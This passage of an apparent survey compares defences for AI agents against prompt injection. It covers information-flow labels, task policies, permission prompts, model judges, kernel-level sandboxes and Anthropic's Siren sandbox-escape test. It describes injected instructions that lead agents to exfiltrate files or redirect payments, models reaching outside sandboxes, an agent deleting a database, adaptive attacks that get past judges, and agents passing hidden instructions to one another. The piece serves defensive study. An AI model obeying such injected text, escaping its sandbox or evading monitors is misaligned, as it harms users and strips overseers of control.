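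### FIDES lets the model look, at a price

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that also separates the two models but plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation has so far, FIDES puts that data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model might see an email's date but not its text.

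The model then has three options. It can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can open the variable, but the whole conversation then takes on the stricter label and later actions may fail the policy check. Or it can query a quarantined model about the contents and restrict the form of the answer.

For instance, a user might want a calendar entry for any meeting requested by email. When asked whether an email requests a meeting, the quarantined model can answer only "true" or "false". A policy may allow a consequential decision to depend on that answer, because a single bit is too small to contain an instruction. The meeting's details then go to the calendar tool in a variable that the planner never opens. An attacker could still put a false meeting in the calendar, but could not make the agent do something else.

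Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion rates below are for harmless tasks.

| | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Workspace tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |

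Adding label checks to an ordinary agent lowers average completion across the four groups from 84% to 42%, while FIDES lowers it to 50%. FIDES does worse on travel tasks because many of the tools those tasks need are allowed even after the agent has read untrusted text, so hiding that text only makes the work harder. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Without the policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because the model could open a variable and then continue as usual.

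The zeros depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which a company facing unknown attackers couldn't do. They also left out a few cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks, such as calls that the policy had blocked.

### Why labels spread to everything

Like FORGE, these systems assume that a model's output depends on everything it has read, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the output. Each new source can therefore make the conversation's label stricter but never looser. After a long session, the agent may hold only untrusted data that almost nobody is allowed to read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion", and it is why so many tasks fail in the table's middle column.

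Finer labels help, but only until the model reads text with different labels together. FIDES labels each field of an email separately, and a web agent could label text by the site it came from.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced the output. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies the messages a response depended on, then regenerates the response from those messages alone, so that it needs only their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes research that would go further, but reports no results for it. A label could record how much information an output carries about each source, or researchers could remove or alter an input and measure how much the agent's actions change. They might also trace the influence through the model's internal workings.

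*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps the cautious labels but adds a second check. Its system, FLOWSEAL, logs every private record that could have influenced a message, then has a model compare the message with those records. This can catch a paraphrase or coded reference that a filter that checks only the message would miss. But the final decision again depends on a model that can make mistakes.

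The last remedy lets someone authorise exceptions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, from declassification, which releases restricted data. Kolluri and colleagues built endorsement into PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES whose planning model also knows the labels and policies. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With the o3-mini model, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human involvement, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that must ask before every consequential call.

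Endorsement is riskier than approving one action, because a user who endorses a malicious email lets it direct all of the agent's later actions. Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because the decision to release private data depends too much on the situation to be made in advance for every case.

### Labels that disappear

All this tracking happens inside the agent's harness, and the labels can be lost when data leaves it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, studied systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Even if every agent runs CaMeL, an agent that receives a message treats it as a request from its user, so untrusted text inside the message becomes trusted. Their multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately,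 and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Losing the labels therefore rarely mattered on this benchmark, although the researchers built an attack that exploited the loss.

Ordinary programs cause the same problem. Suppose an agent runs a script that reads the quarterly report and saves a summary. The harness receives only the script's output, and the new file has no label. If the agent opens the summary the next day, nothing indicates that it contains private data.

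FLOWSH, the shell that holds back file changes until a policy permits them, also tracks labels through the operating system. It records which files a command opens and which servers it contacts, then combines their labels into one label for the command. It stores that label with every file the command changes, so in a later session the summary's label would still list only the user and the accountant as readers.

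Older systems such as Flume did similar tracking on Linux, but Flume could block a program from reading a confidential file merely because the program had a public network connection open. FLOWSH waits until the program tries to send something.

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH on 17 office tasks, each run three times, with a simulated user who always made the right decision. FLOWSH completed 88.2% of runs, with 1.2 approval requests per completed run. An agent that had to ask about every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe completed 96.1%, with 6.7 requests per completed run. With no user to approve actions, FLOWSH blocked all 40 attacks and completed all 24 runs that didn't mix untrusted and confidential data, but only 6 of the 27 that did. Label spread does the most harm in runs like those 27, and much office work resembles them.

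FLOWSH also gives each server a single label, so it couldn't separate a user's account from an attacker's at the same host, which is the distinction that mattered in the Cowork upload.

### What a label says about an action

Labels record who could have influenced an action and who may receive the data, two facts that a sandbox lacks. They record very little else about the action. FIDES restricts the data that an agent sends directly, but someone who can watch the agent's tool calls may still learn something from which calls it makes. A malicious email could also make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the agent could send that summary without breaking any rule.

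Labels are also hard to use when a tool has no fixed meaning. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that work through a computer's screen, and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The plan's structure remained protected, but the researchers found data policies hard to apply because a click can log in or delete data depending on where it lands.

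Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that information flow control can't guarantee safety when a model invents facts or misunderstands the task. In one test, Costa and colleagues asked an agent to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment and changed the password without reading the payment's description, which was hidden in a variable. Because the agent had read only trusted data, the policy allowed the change.

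Tracking where data came from would probably not have stopped the agent from deleting PocketOS's database either. If the project's files counted as trusted, so did the access token the agent found in one of them. Deleting the volume also sent no private data to anyone.

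## Who decides what a task stated in plain language permits?

Whether an agent may delete a database depends on what the user's request covered, and requests are often vague about that. The user can decide each time the question comes up. A model can decide instead, by writing rules for the task in advance or by judging each action as the agent proposes it.

Some requests leave much more undecided than others. *Trident* (2026), which presents a defence of the same name, sorts them by how much of the plan depends on text the agent hasn't read yet. A request to tell Jane the user will be 15 minutes late specifies the whole action. A request to finish the pending jobs in Jane's email about a weekend party specifies the email's sender and subject, but the actions depend on its contents. If the user just asks the agent to do what Jane's email says, no policy can always distinguish what the user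 wanted from what an attacker wrote.

### Asking the user each time

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask the user before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic expected this to work because most users were developers, who can usually read a shell command and understand its risks. But users approved about 93% of the permission prompts, and within weeks Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

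Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so even a careful user would approve most of it, and the 93% approval rate doesn't show how many harmful actions got through. It does show that prompts rarely change what happens, which makes it easy for users to stop reading them.

Anthropic also found that experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to watch the agent's overall direction instead of checking each step. This only works if users can tell when the agent goes off course, which Anthropic expects to become harder as agents write more ambitious commands and work in groups. Interrupting the agent also doesn't take back an email it has already sent.

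When Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox to Claude Code, the number of permission prompts fell by 84%. The sandbox can check whether a file is inside the project folder, but a user still has to decide, for example, who should get the quarterly report. For Claude Cowork, whose users often can't read shell commands, Anthropic decided that a fixed boundary was safer than asking users to approve exceptions.

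### A policy for one task

Tsai and Bagdasarian's *Contextual Agent Security: A Policy for Every Purpose* (2025) proposes Conseca, which has a language model write a new policy for each task because whether an action is appropriate depends on its context. Deleting an email is fine if the user wants to clear out junk, but not if the user only asked for a summary. Ordinary software checks the agent's proposed actions against the policy, and people can read the policy to see what it allows.

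The model writes the policy from trusted context only, a feature *Trident* shares. In the email example, the model would receive the user's request but not the web page with the hidden instruction. The page might still fool the agent, but it couldn't change the rule about recipients.

The disadvantage of writing a policy in advance is that the model has to predict what the task will need. That is fairly easy when the request names every action, but much harder when what the agent should do depends on an email it hasn't read yet. The policy may be too narrow for the agent to finish the work, or so broad that it permits an attack. Progent avoids this by updating its policy as the agent reads, but then an attacker's text can influence the updates.

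### How Trident limits a policy written by a model

Trident is designed to let the policy adapt without giving untrusted text control over it. In the paper's example, Jane, the user's manager, has forwarded a caterer's email about a team event. The user asks the agent to carry out the requests in the email, pay from the team account and let Jane know when it is done. An attacker has added two lines to the email, one with new bank details and one requesting a list of attendees with their dietary and access needs.

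Like CaMeL, Trident has a planner that never reads untrusted text and a second model that reads it but has no permissions. Trident adds a third model, which writes the policy from the user's request, the tool definitions and the administrator's rules. It finishes the policy before any model reads the email. A reference monitor, which is ordinary software, checks everything the three models produce.

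The monitor applies three layers of policy:

1. **The root policy** covers every task of a certain kind. The administrator writes it, and neither the agent nor the user can change it. In the example, it allows payments of up to $5,000 to three vendors on file, and email to colleagues and to those vendors' contacts.
2. **The task ceiling** narrows the root policy to this request. The policy model writes it, and here it allows one payment and replies to Jane and one vendor contact.
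3. **The task policy** lists what the agent may do at the moment. At first, the agent can read Jane's email and reply to her, but it can't pay anyone.

The task policy can grow through templates, which are rules with a blank for a value that isn't known yet. The payment template allows one payment, and the account number must come from a vendor record. When the agent looks up the caterer, the monitor copies the account number from the caterer's record into the rule, and the agent can then pay. The attacker's account number comes from the email, so it can't fill the blank. The request for the attendee list fails too, because the address it gives isn't on file. But no trusted record contains the amount owed, so the amount comes from the email, and only the $5,000 cap limits it.

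Before the task starts, a checker proves that the layers fit inside each other. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* can allow, then the checker requires

*A*(initial task policy) ⊆ *A*(task ceiling) ⊆ *A*(root policy).

It makes the same comparison for whole sequences of calls, because several payments that are each within a cap can together exceed it. It also confirms that every permitted way of filling a template stays within the ceiling.

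If the agent proposes a call that the root policy allows but the narrower policies don't, the monitor usually asks the user to approve it. It shows every argument and whether each is trusted, and an approval covers that exact call once. If the root policy forbids the call, the monitor refuses it without asking. This partly protects inattentive users, because they can't approve anything the root policy forbids.

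The monitor approves a call whose inputs are all trusted without asking the user, as long as the root policy allows it. This makes sense against prompt injection, which is the threat Trident addresses. But if an agent misunderstands a request without reading anything hostile, it could go beyond its task policy without the monitor ever asking the user.

### How much an email can tell the planner

The planner has to learn something about the email to do its work. As in FIDES, it can ask the second model questions with a fixed set of possible answers, but here the monitor counts each answer toward a limit measured in bits. A question with *n* possible answers uses log₂ *n* bits. Asking whether the email contains an invoice uses 1 bit, and asking which of the three vendors sent it uses about 1.58. Free text, such as a drafted reply, stays hidden from the planner, although the agent can still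 put it in an email.

An attacker may also influence whether a call succeeds or fails, so the monitor counts these outcomes against a second budget. If the two budgets are β and σ, the attacker's possible texts can produce at most 2^(β+σ) different courses of action in total, if the user's responses and the models' randomness are held fixed. If both budgets are zero, the attacker can't change the plan. The researchers checked the proofs in Lean.

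The bound is loose at the budgets that real tasks need. In one set of tests, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, depending on the model. Budgets of that size would allow about 17 million to 69 billion courses of action. Even one bit can select a harmful action if the policy permits it. In these tests, *Trident* set the budgets too high to stop anything, so its results come from the policies, the user's approvals and hiding the text.

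### What Trident's tests found

The tests used ReplanInject, a new benchmark of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on the same text that contains the attack. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the models tested. The tests used two models for CaMeL and FIDES and four for the others.

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks if the user approves everything | Successful attacks if the user rejects every request that shows the attacker's call |
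| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 20.2–68.1% | 12.9–68.1% | No requests |
| CaMeL | 8.8–9.8% | 0% | No requests |
| FIDES | 3.3–5.1% | 0–0.1% | No requests |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6–75.2% | 6.0–6.5% | 0% |
| Progent | 33.9–68.7% | 7.0–41.8% | 5.8–11.9% |
| Trident | 54.2–74.2% | 3.4–4.8% | 0% |

CaMeL and ordinary FIDES are very secure here but complete almost none of the tasks, because they restrict how untrusted text can influence the plan and these tasks depend on that influence. Progent completes more tasks, but some attacks succeed against it even with a careful user. FIDES with approvals completes more tasks than Trident when the model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, but far fewer when it is GPT-4.1.

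Trident asked for approval about once per attacked run, and only 5.7% to 8.8% of its requests showed the attacker's call. A user who approved every request without reading it would therefore be right more than nine times in ten. Attacks are presumably much rarer in ordinary work, so the user would have even less reason to keep reading. The zero in the last column thus depends on users staying attentive, and Anthropic found that people lose attention. Small lapses would do limited damage, however. *Trident* estimates that if a user wrongly approved one in ten of the requests that showed the attacker's call, at most 0.6% of attacks would succeed.

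Vague requests remain difficult. On the 18 tasks where the text decides which actions to take, Trident completed 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs. On the three tasks where the user only says where to look, 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything.

With GPT-4.1, the level of detail in the administrator's root policy made little difference to how often the agent completed its task. When the researchers replaced the policy with a generic one that allowed every read and required a task rule or an approval for every write, the agent completed 52.5% of attacked runs, compared with 54.2% before, and asked for approval slightly more often. A detailed root policy mainly helps by refusing some calls automatically and limiting what a mistaken approval can do. It can also have gaps, and in a separate test on AgentDojo, one attack succeeded without any approval because the root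 policy let every task visit web pages.

Trident is also expensive, at $0.10 to $0.24 a run, compared with at most $0.045 without a defence. The researchers deliberately avoided the newest models because these resist the attacks in such benchmarks too well to show what a defence adds.

### Does the policy match the request?

Trident proves that the policy model's rules stay within the administrator's rules, but not that they match the user's request. If the policy model misread the request and allowed a payment to the wrong vendor on file, every check would still pass.

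The missing step is to turn a plain-language source, such as a user's request or a company's rules, into a formal policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this verifiable policy generation. The paper requires mutual entailment, meaning that the source and the policy must agree on which actions are authorised in every state the system can reach. If the policy allows more than the source, the agent can do things nobody authorised, and if it allows less, the agent can't finish the task.

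Nobody can check this criterion directly because plain language is ambiguous, so any automatic check will sometimes be wrong. Most existing systems have a model translate the request and don't validate the result. The paper divides the problem into three open parts:

- **Grounding.** *N* and *P* can only agree relative to a fixed set of names and meanings. "Send the quarterly report to my accountant" doesn't specify which file is the report or who the accountant is.
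- **Checkability.** Even with those meanings fixed, something has to compare a sentence with a formal rule. The open question is whether a simpler policy language, or a set form for requests, could make this comparison reliable enough to be useful.
- **Synthesis.** The program that translates *N* into *P* should come with a limit on how far the two can differ. It should also be able to refine the policy as the task changes.

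Trident makes some progress on the first two. Its vendor records link the word "caterer" to a particular account, though only where somebody maintains such records. Its policy model can select and narrow an administrator's template but can't create one, which restricts what the model can write. On the third part, Trident's guarantee limits how far the policy can go beyond the administrator's rules, but not how far it can differ from the request.

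A careful translation wouldn't help much if the user doesn't know in advance what the task requires, because there is no complete *N* for a policy to match.

### A model that judges each action

A model can judge whether a task permits an action, so nobody has to write a formal policy. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model checks actions before they run, and the user doesn't have to approve each one. The model can use context that no rule mentions. For example, it could classify deleting a database as outside a request to tidy up some code, even if nobody thought to forbid the deletion.

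Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to finish its task by going further than the user wanted. Anthropic has also reported that auto mode blocks about 0.4% of benign commands, so a session with 500 harmless commands would have about two wrong refusals, which is far less disruptive than asking the user about every command.

The share of refusals that are correct depends on how often agents overreach. If one action in a thousand is overeager, then in 100,000 actions auto mode would stop 83 of the 100 overeager ones and about 400 harmless ones, so only about one refusal in six would be correct. The other 17 would go ahead, and the harm they did would depend on what other controls were in place.

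*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using such a judge as the reference monitor. Engineers can specify which requests an ordinary monitor should allow, then try to prove that it follows the specification. No such specification exists for a language model, so nobody can prove that it will apply the intended policy consistently. Even if the model's output is deterministic, an attacker can change the input until the model makes a mistake. Attackers can also combine separate attacks on the agent and its judge.

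Repeated attempts matter for the same reason. On a test of resistance to prompt injection, Anthropic found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The test measured the agent's own model, not auto mode, but an attacker could presumably try repeatedly against a judge too. The judge in Li's comparison with ShellPlan let 6 of 90 attacks succeed.

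The usual reply is that the judge is only one layer. Anthropic agrees that model-based protection will never be completely effective and says it can't stand alone. The sandbox still restricts the agent when the judge is wrong, and the judge can stop some harmful actions that the sandbox allows. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also accepts this combination and gives Claude Code as an example, though it notes that Claude Code's operating-system sandbox is optional.

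This reply is convincing when a second layer can stop the action. But Anthropic says auto mode is designed for cases where defences in the environment aren't available, and then nothing else may stop the action if the judge makes a mistake. Even with a sandbox, the judge may be the only protection against an email to the wrong person. A judge that relies on the user's intent also can't help when the user has pasted in an attacker's prompt, as in Anthropic's exercise with the leaked cloud credentials.

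### Siren and stated rules

The agent also interprets the request every time it chooses an action. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's Siren test, which measures what models do when the request doesn't settle whether they may leave a sandbox. Each scenario gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something outside that would help it finish, such as a file or a credential. Nobody tells the model that it may go outside.

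*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Siren has 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, and that Anthropic ran six Claude models without the safeguards included in its products. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that a second, hardened sandbox surrounds the weak one to protect real systems.

Siren counts reaching outside separately from misaligned use, which is using what is there in a way no reasonable reading of the task allows. Recent models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for the older Mythos 5. 杨 writes that Anthropic isn't sure why newer models do better but suspects that training on boundaries helped.

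Stating the rules was the most effective single measure. Anthropic named the type of sandbox in the system prompt and listed six rules about its limits, including one requiring the model to stop and say so if the task needed something it hadn't been given. This reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, bringing the rate to about 2% or less for the recent models.

Other parts of the prompt had an effect too. Faisal reports the following changes:

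| Change | Effect on how often models reached outside |
| :- | :- |
| Removing deadlines and warnings about cost | At most 6 percentage points |
| Removing wording that granted wide control of the machine, or that asked for a thorough search and a list of what the model had checked | 23 to 26 points lower in five of the six models |
| Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox | 7 to 33 points lower |

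The models were much more likely to leave their sandbox when the prompt included a harmless-sounding instruction to search thoroughly, even though a user who wrote it probably wouldn't mean to permit that. The reporting tool probably helps because it gives the model an alternative to exploiting the weakness or abandoning the task. In Anthropic's replays of its security incidents, a model similarly stopped once it had an approved way to end the task.

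O'Rahilly and Kaviani also used Siren to test and tune auto mode. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* that auto mode blocked 96% to 100% of the cases of misaligned use in offline replays. This result is newer than the 83% figure, but the replays cover a narrower kind of behaviour than overeager actions in general, and a judge is likely to do well on a test its developers used to tune it. The result therefore doesn't show that auto mode now catches nearly everything.

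Models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios when stated rules, auto mode and the reporting tool were used together. Misaligned use fell to 0% for five of the six models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

Faisal concludes that clear rules "do more than any wall". Siren can't support that conclusion, because every sandbox in it has a planted weakness, so it never compares rules with a sound sandbox. 杨 reports Anthropic's caution that these measures don't replace configuring and patching the sandbox properly, and that the rates don't measure risk in real use. A rule in the prompt may also lose some of its effect during a long run, as a reminder did in Anthropic's replays.

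## Should checks sit at the tool call, in the kernel or at both?

Rules in a prompt and models that judge tool calls act on what an agent asks for, while a sandbox acts on what programs do, without information about why they do it. Several research systems try to combine the two levels. One matches records from both levels after the actions have happened, and others turn a decision about a task or a tool call into limits on the programs that carry it out.

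### AgentSight: matching two records

AgentSight, the monitor that reads an agent's exchanges with its model, also uses kernel probes to record when programs start, open files and connect to the network. A filter keeps only the events from the agent and its descendant processes. The probes use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs at chosen points in the kernel or in an application. Before running each program, the kernel checks that it will finish and can't corrupt memory.

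The hard part is working out which events a given model response caused. Zheng and colleagues use three clues:

- **Process ancestry:** AgentSight keeps a tree of which process started which, so it can trace a script's file write back to the agent.
- **Timing:** it links a response to events that follow within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching arguments:** it searches later system calls for file names, web addresses and commands that appeared in the response.

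A second language model, prompted to act as a security analyst, then reads the combined trace and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues write that the clues "definitively establish" cause, which is too strong. Ancestry ties an event to the agent but not to a particular response. A test suite may still be running minutes after the response that started it, and a script can build a file name that never appeared in the model's output. The clues probably work best for short commands, which make up much of what a coding agent runs.

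In the main security test, an agent had to download and build a software project whose README file pointed it to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent obeyed the prompt, read a system file that lists user accounts and sent it to an outside server, using a command that looked like a build step. AgentSight merged the 521 events it recorded into 37 for the second model to read. That model flagged an attack with high confidence and described the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. This was a single attack, and the paper gives no rate of false alarms, so we can't tell how reliable such warnings are.

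AgentSight slowed three developer tasks by 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%, an average of 2.9%, with only three runs of each task in each condition. The second model works separately from the agent, so these figures presumably leave out the resources it uses.

AgentSight observes actions but doesn't block them. In the test, the file had already left before the second model read about it. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, judges an action before it runs. In the email example, the combined record would contain nearly everything a judge needs, including the user's request, the address in the draft and the connection to the mail service. But the second model would also read the web page's hidden instruction, so an attacker could try to mislead both models.

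### AgentKernel: turning a decision into kernel rules

Making every file access wait for a language model would be far too slow. AgentKernel, the design by Zou and colleagues, therefore decides once, before the tool starts. It has four steps:

1. Fixed rules check the tool, its arguments and the agent's permissions.
2. If those rules can't settle the matter, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's goal, and it may ask a person to confirm.
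3. A privileged program works out which files, network addresses and DNS queries to allow, and installs that list in the kernel as eBPF probes. The list also covers every process that the tool starts.
4. Afterwards, another component compares what happened with the agent's plan. It reports steps that are missing, extra or out of order, and steps the agent claimed but never took.

The agent's permissions are the intersection of what the developer declared, what the operator granted and what the current context allows, so a careless operator can't give the agent more permissions than the developer declared.

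Zou and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "Semantic–Syscall Closure". Let *t* be a tool call, *M* the access that the tool declares it needs, and *S* the most that the agent may ever do. The semantic check computes

Allow(*t*) = SemanticEval(*t*, *S*, *M*, taint),

where taint stands for the labels on the data behind the call. The property states that neither the tool nor any process descended from it can make a system call outside Allow(*t*), whatever the tool's code does.

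This should stop the patch-checking tool that Joos and Pradel built. The tool doesn't need to delete a system file to check patches, so the list would leave that file out and the deletion would fail, however harmless the tool call looked.

The email example is harder because sending the report to the accountant takes the same system calls as sending it to the stranger. The mail program needs the draft, the report and a connection to the mail service to email the accountant, so Allow(*t*) has to include all three, which also permits the email to the stranger. Only the semantic check can distinguish the two, by refusing the email to the stranger before the mail program starts. If something changes the address in the draft to the stranger's after that check, the report goes to the stranger even though Semantic–Syscall Closure still holds.

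The semantic check might also miss the stranger's address. The fixed rules check things such as paths, commands and domains, which are all ordinary here. If the rules find nothing doubtful, the language model never checks the recipient. Taint labels could help, because the hidden instruction came from a web page, but they also tend to spread to harmless actions. AgentKernel labels each item in the agent's memory separately to limit this. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who blurs the boundaries between sources could then get a label that is too lenient.

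They write that the property "closes the gap" between the two levels. It closes the gap for tools that do more than they declare, but not when an agent uses a permitted tool for the wrong purpose.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. The agent must have no route to models, tools or storage except through AgentKernel, so a forgotten credential could break the guarantee. The host's kernel must enforce the list correctly, which is a strong assumption given how many kernel flaws AI models now find. The language model in the second step is part of the trusted software, and nobody has measured how well it resists attack. The paper also describes pausing a process that breaks the rules, but if data has already left by then, refusing the request would have been more useful.

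Semantic–Syscall Closure is so far a design goal. Zou and colleagues report no measurements of speed or security, and they haven't checked their properties with a proof assistant.

### AgenticOS: taking away general-purpose calls

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a more radical change in *AgenticOS*. They argue that users authorise a task, while operating systems grant general abilities, such as opening files and starting processes, which an attacker can combine to do almost anything. An agent in AgenticOS would instead have calls for sending a message, fetching a document or running a unit test, with no direct access to the general system calls.

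Before the agent starts, a manifest lists the documents it may read, where its output may go, which web domains and tools it may use, and which actions need a person's approval. A builder program then assembles an environment that contains only the calls the manifest covers. If the manifest doesn't mention the network, the environment has no network functions. A gateway outside the environment holds the passwords and makes all outside connections.

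AgenticOS would handle the email example better than AgentKernel. The manifest could name the accountant as the only recipient, though someone would still have to enter the right address. Because the gateway sends the message, the agent has no lower-level connection it could use to reach the stranger.

Several permitted calls can together leak data. An agent could fetch private data, summarise it and send the summary out, so AgenticOS would also need to track labels. An agent could also leak small amounts of data through the timing or length of its messages. A manifest may also misdescribe what the agent's code does. Zhao and colleagues call this intent drift and acknowledge that no analysis can rule it out for arbitrary code. They assume manifests come from a trusted source but also have the agent submit its own, and the paper doesn't fully reconcile the two.

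Existing programs couldn't run unmodified inside this environment. This is a serious drawback for a coding agent, because compilers, package managers and test suites all depend on ordinary system calls. As with ShellPlan, a call that runs a unit test can't control what the test does. Zhao and colleagues describe AgenticOS as a "conceptual architecture" and report no working version or measurements.

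### Sandlock: isolation that the harness can tighten

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for individual processes that runs on recent versions of Linux and needs no administrator rights, container image or virtual machine.

Sandlock chooses where to enforce each rule based on when the information needed to check it is available. It loads fixed rules, such as which folders a program may read, into the kernel before the program starts. It enforces these with seccomp and Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process restrict its own access to files and network ports. A supervisor process outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on a request's details, such as a connection's address. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the request.

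Janus, which also relied on a separate process to judge system calls, suffered from race conditions, so Wang and Zheng designed the supervisor to avoid them. When a program asks for a connection that needs approval, the supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself, so the program can't switch addresses after the check.

The harness can also tighten the policy while a program runs, using context that a fixed policy lacks. For example, installing packages requires the network, but the tests that follow may not, so the harness can withdraw network access for the rest of the run when the test runner starts. The protection comes from withdrawing access. Wang and Zheng warn that a program's name is only a signal, because hostile code can use another name.

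Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup, and the same small program took about 44 times as long to run in Docker. Redis, a database, ran as fast inside Sandlock as outside it, within measurement error. Wang and Zheng also tested whether Sandlock allowed or refused actions as its policy required, and it passed all ten tests. These were simple cases, such as reading a forbidden file, so they provide little evidence of how well Sandlock would stop a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng still recommend a microVM when hostile users share a machine.

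Sandlock has no rule about email recipients, but a developer can use it to protect the report by splitting the task into stages with different permissions. One stage could look up the tax deadline online without access to the report, and another could email the report without reading the web page. The hidden instruction would then reach only the stage that can't access the report. This works if the accountant's address comes from the user and the stages don't need to exchange much. If the first stage passes text to the second, an attacker may influence that text, and Sandlock doesn't check it. The developer also has to find a sound way to split the task, which may be impossible when the task's instructions are in an email the agent hasn't read.

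| System | What exists | What the researchers measured | Could it stop the email to the stranger? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| AgentSight | Working monitor | Slowdown on three tasks, and three case studies | No, but it could report the email afterwards |
| AgentKernel | Design | Nothing yet | Only if the semantic check refuses the tool call |
| AgenticOS | Design | Nothing yet | Yes, if the manifest names the accountant |
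| Sandlock | Working sandbox | Startup time, speed and ten policy checks | Only by keeping the web page away from the stage that sends email |

Two of these four exist as software, but each either doesn't block actions or doesn't judge their purpose. The other two would do both but are still designs. FLOWSH, which combines labels with control over a program's files and connections, is further along, though it can't separate two accounts at the same service.

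### Should isolation come first?

Anthropic recommends containing agents through their environment first and steering the model's behaviour second. Its main argument is that agents are new but their effects on a computer are not. They "still read files, open sockets, and spawn processes", and engineers have long experience of controlling all three. (A socket is a program's end of a network connection.)

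Anthropic's experience supports this view. Across its products, seccomp, gVisor and the software that runs its virtual machines all held up, while components Anthropic had written itself failed, including the proxy that let files out of Cowork. Anthropic concludes that the weakest layer is often the one you built yourself. This counts against designs such as AgentKernel, which would require trusting a lot of new code, including language models.

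But mature tools could not have prevented the Cowork leak, because no system call filter or virtual machine could have distinguished the user's account from the attacker's. Anthropic fixed the leak with another custom proxy. Developers can avoid writing their own virtual machine software, but somebody still has to write the code that relates an action to a task.

Isolation can also hide what an agent does. Many companies use software to detect attacks on their computers, and some found that it couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. To use a monitor like AgentSight, a company would have to put the monitor's kernel probes inside the virtual machine, where an agent with root access might interfere with them.

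Anthropic also compares who can switch a sandbox off. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, so a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can lead to a command running without it. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no outside process could grant an exception. Combining the two levels is safest when a tool-call decision can tighten the sandbox but never loosen it, as Li also recommends for shell commands.

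Some security researchers doubt that ordinary isolation is still strong enough. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) agrees with Dinaburg that a standard virtual machine won't contain an agent skilled at attacking software.

Developers rarely have to choose between the two levels to save running time, since Sandlock and ShellPlan each add only milliseconds, but they do have to divide engineers' time between them. A good sandbox can serve many tasks, while rules about purpose take new work for each kind of task. This is a practical reason to start with isolation, even for a developer who expects most failures to involve permitted actions.

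### Separate sandboxes and shared messages

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes a problem that better isolation around each agent would not solve. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package registry, and those instructions changed what other agents did.

Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that email, Slack or shared documents could serve the same purpose as the registry, and that personal agents belonging to different people could replace the training runs. Green calls the ingredients "the two halves of a worm": text that takes over an agent, and an agent that passes the text on to the next one. OpenAI's researchers have published evidence that models will spread self-replicating prompt injections, though as of September 2026 Green knew of no cases outside tests.

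A sandbox would limit what each hijacked agent could do to its own machine, but it wouldn't stop the worm from spreading, because the worm would travel in messages the agents are supposed to send and read. A check on the tool call has a better chance of stopping it, since the check can inspect the text and the recipient. But a single forwarded message may look ordinary, and the pattern may be visible only to someone who can compare messages from many users.

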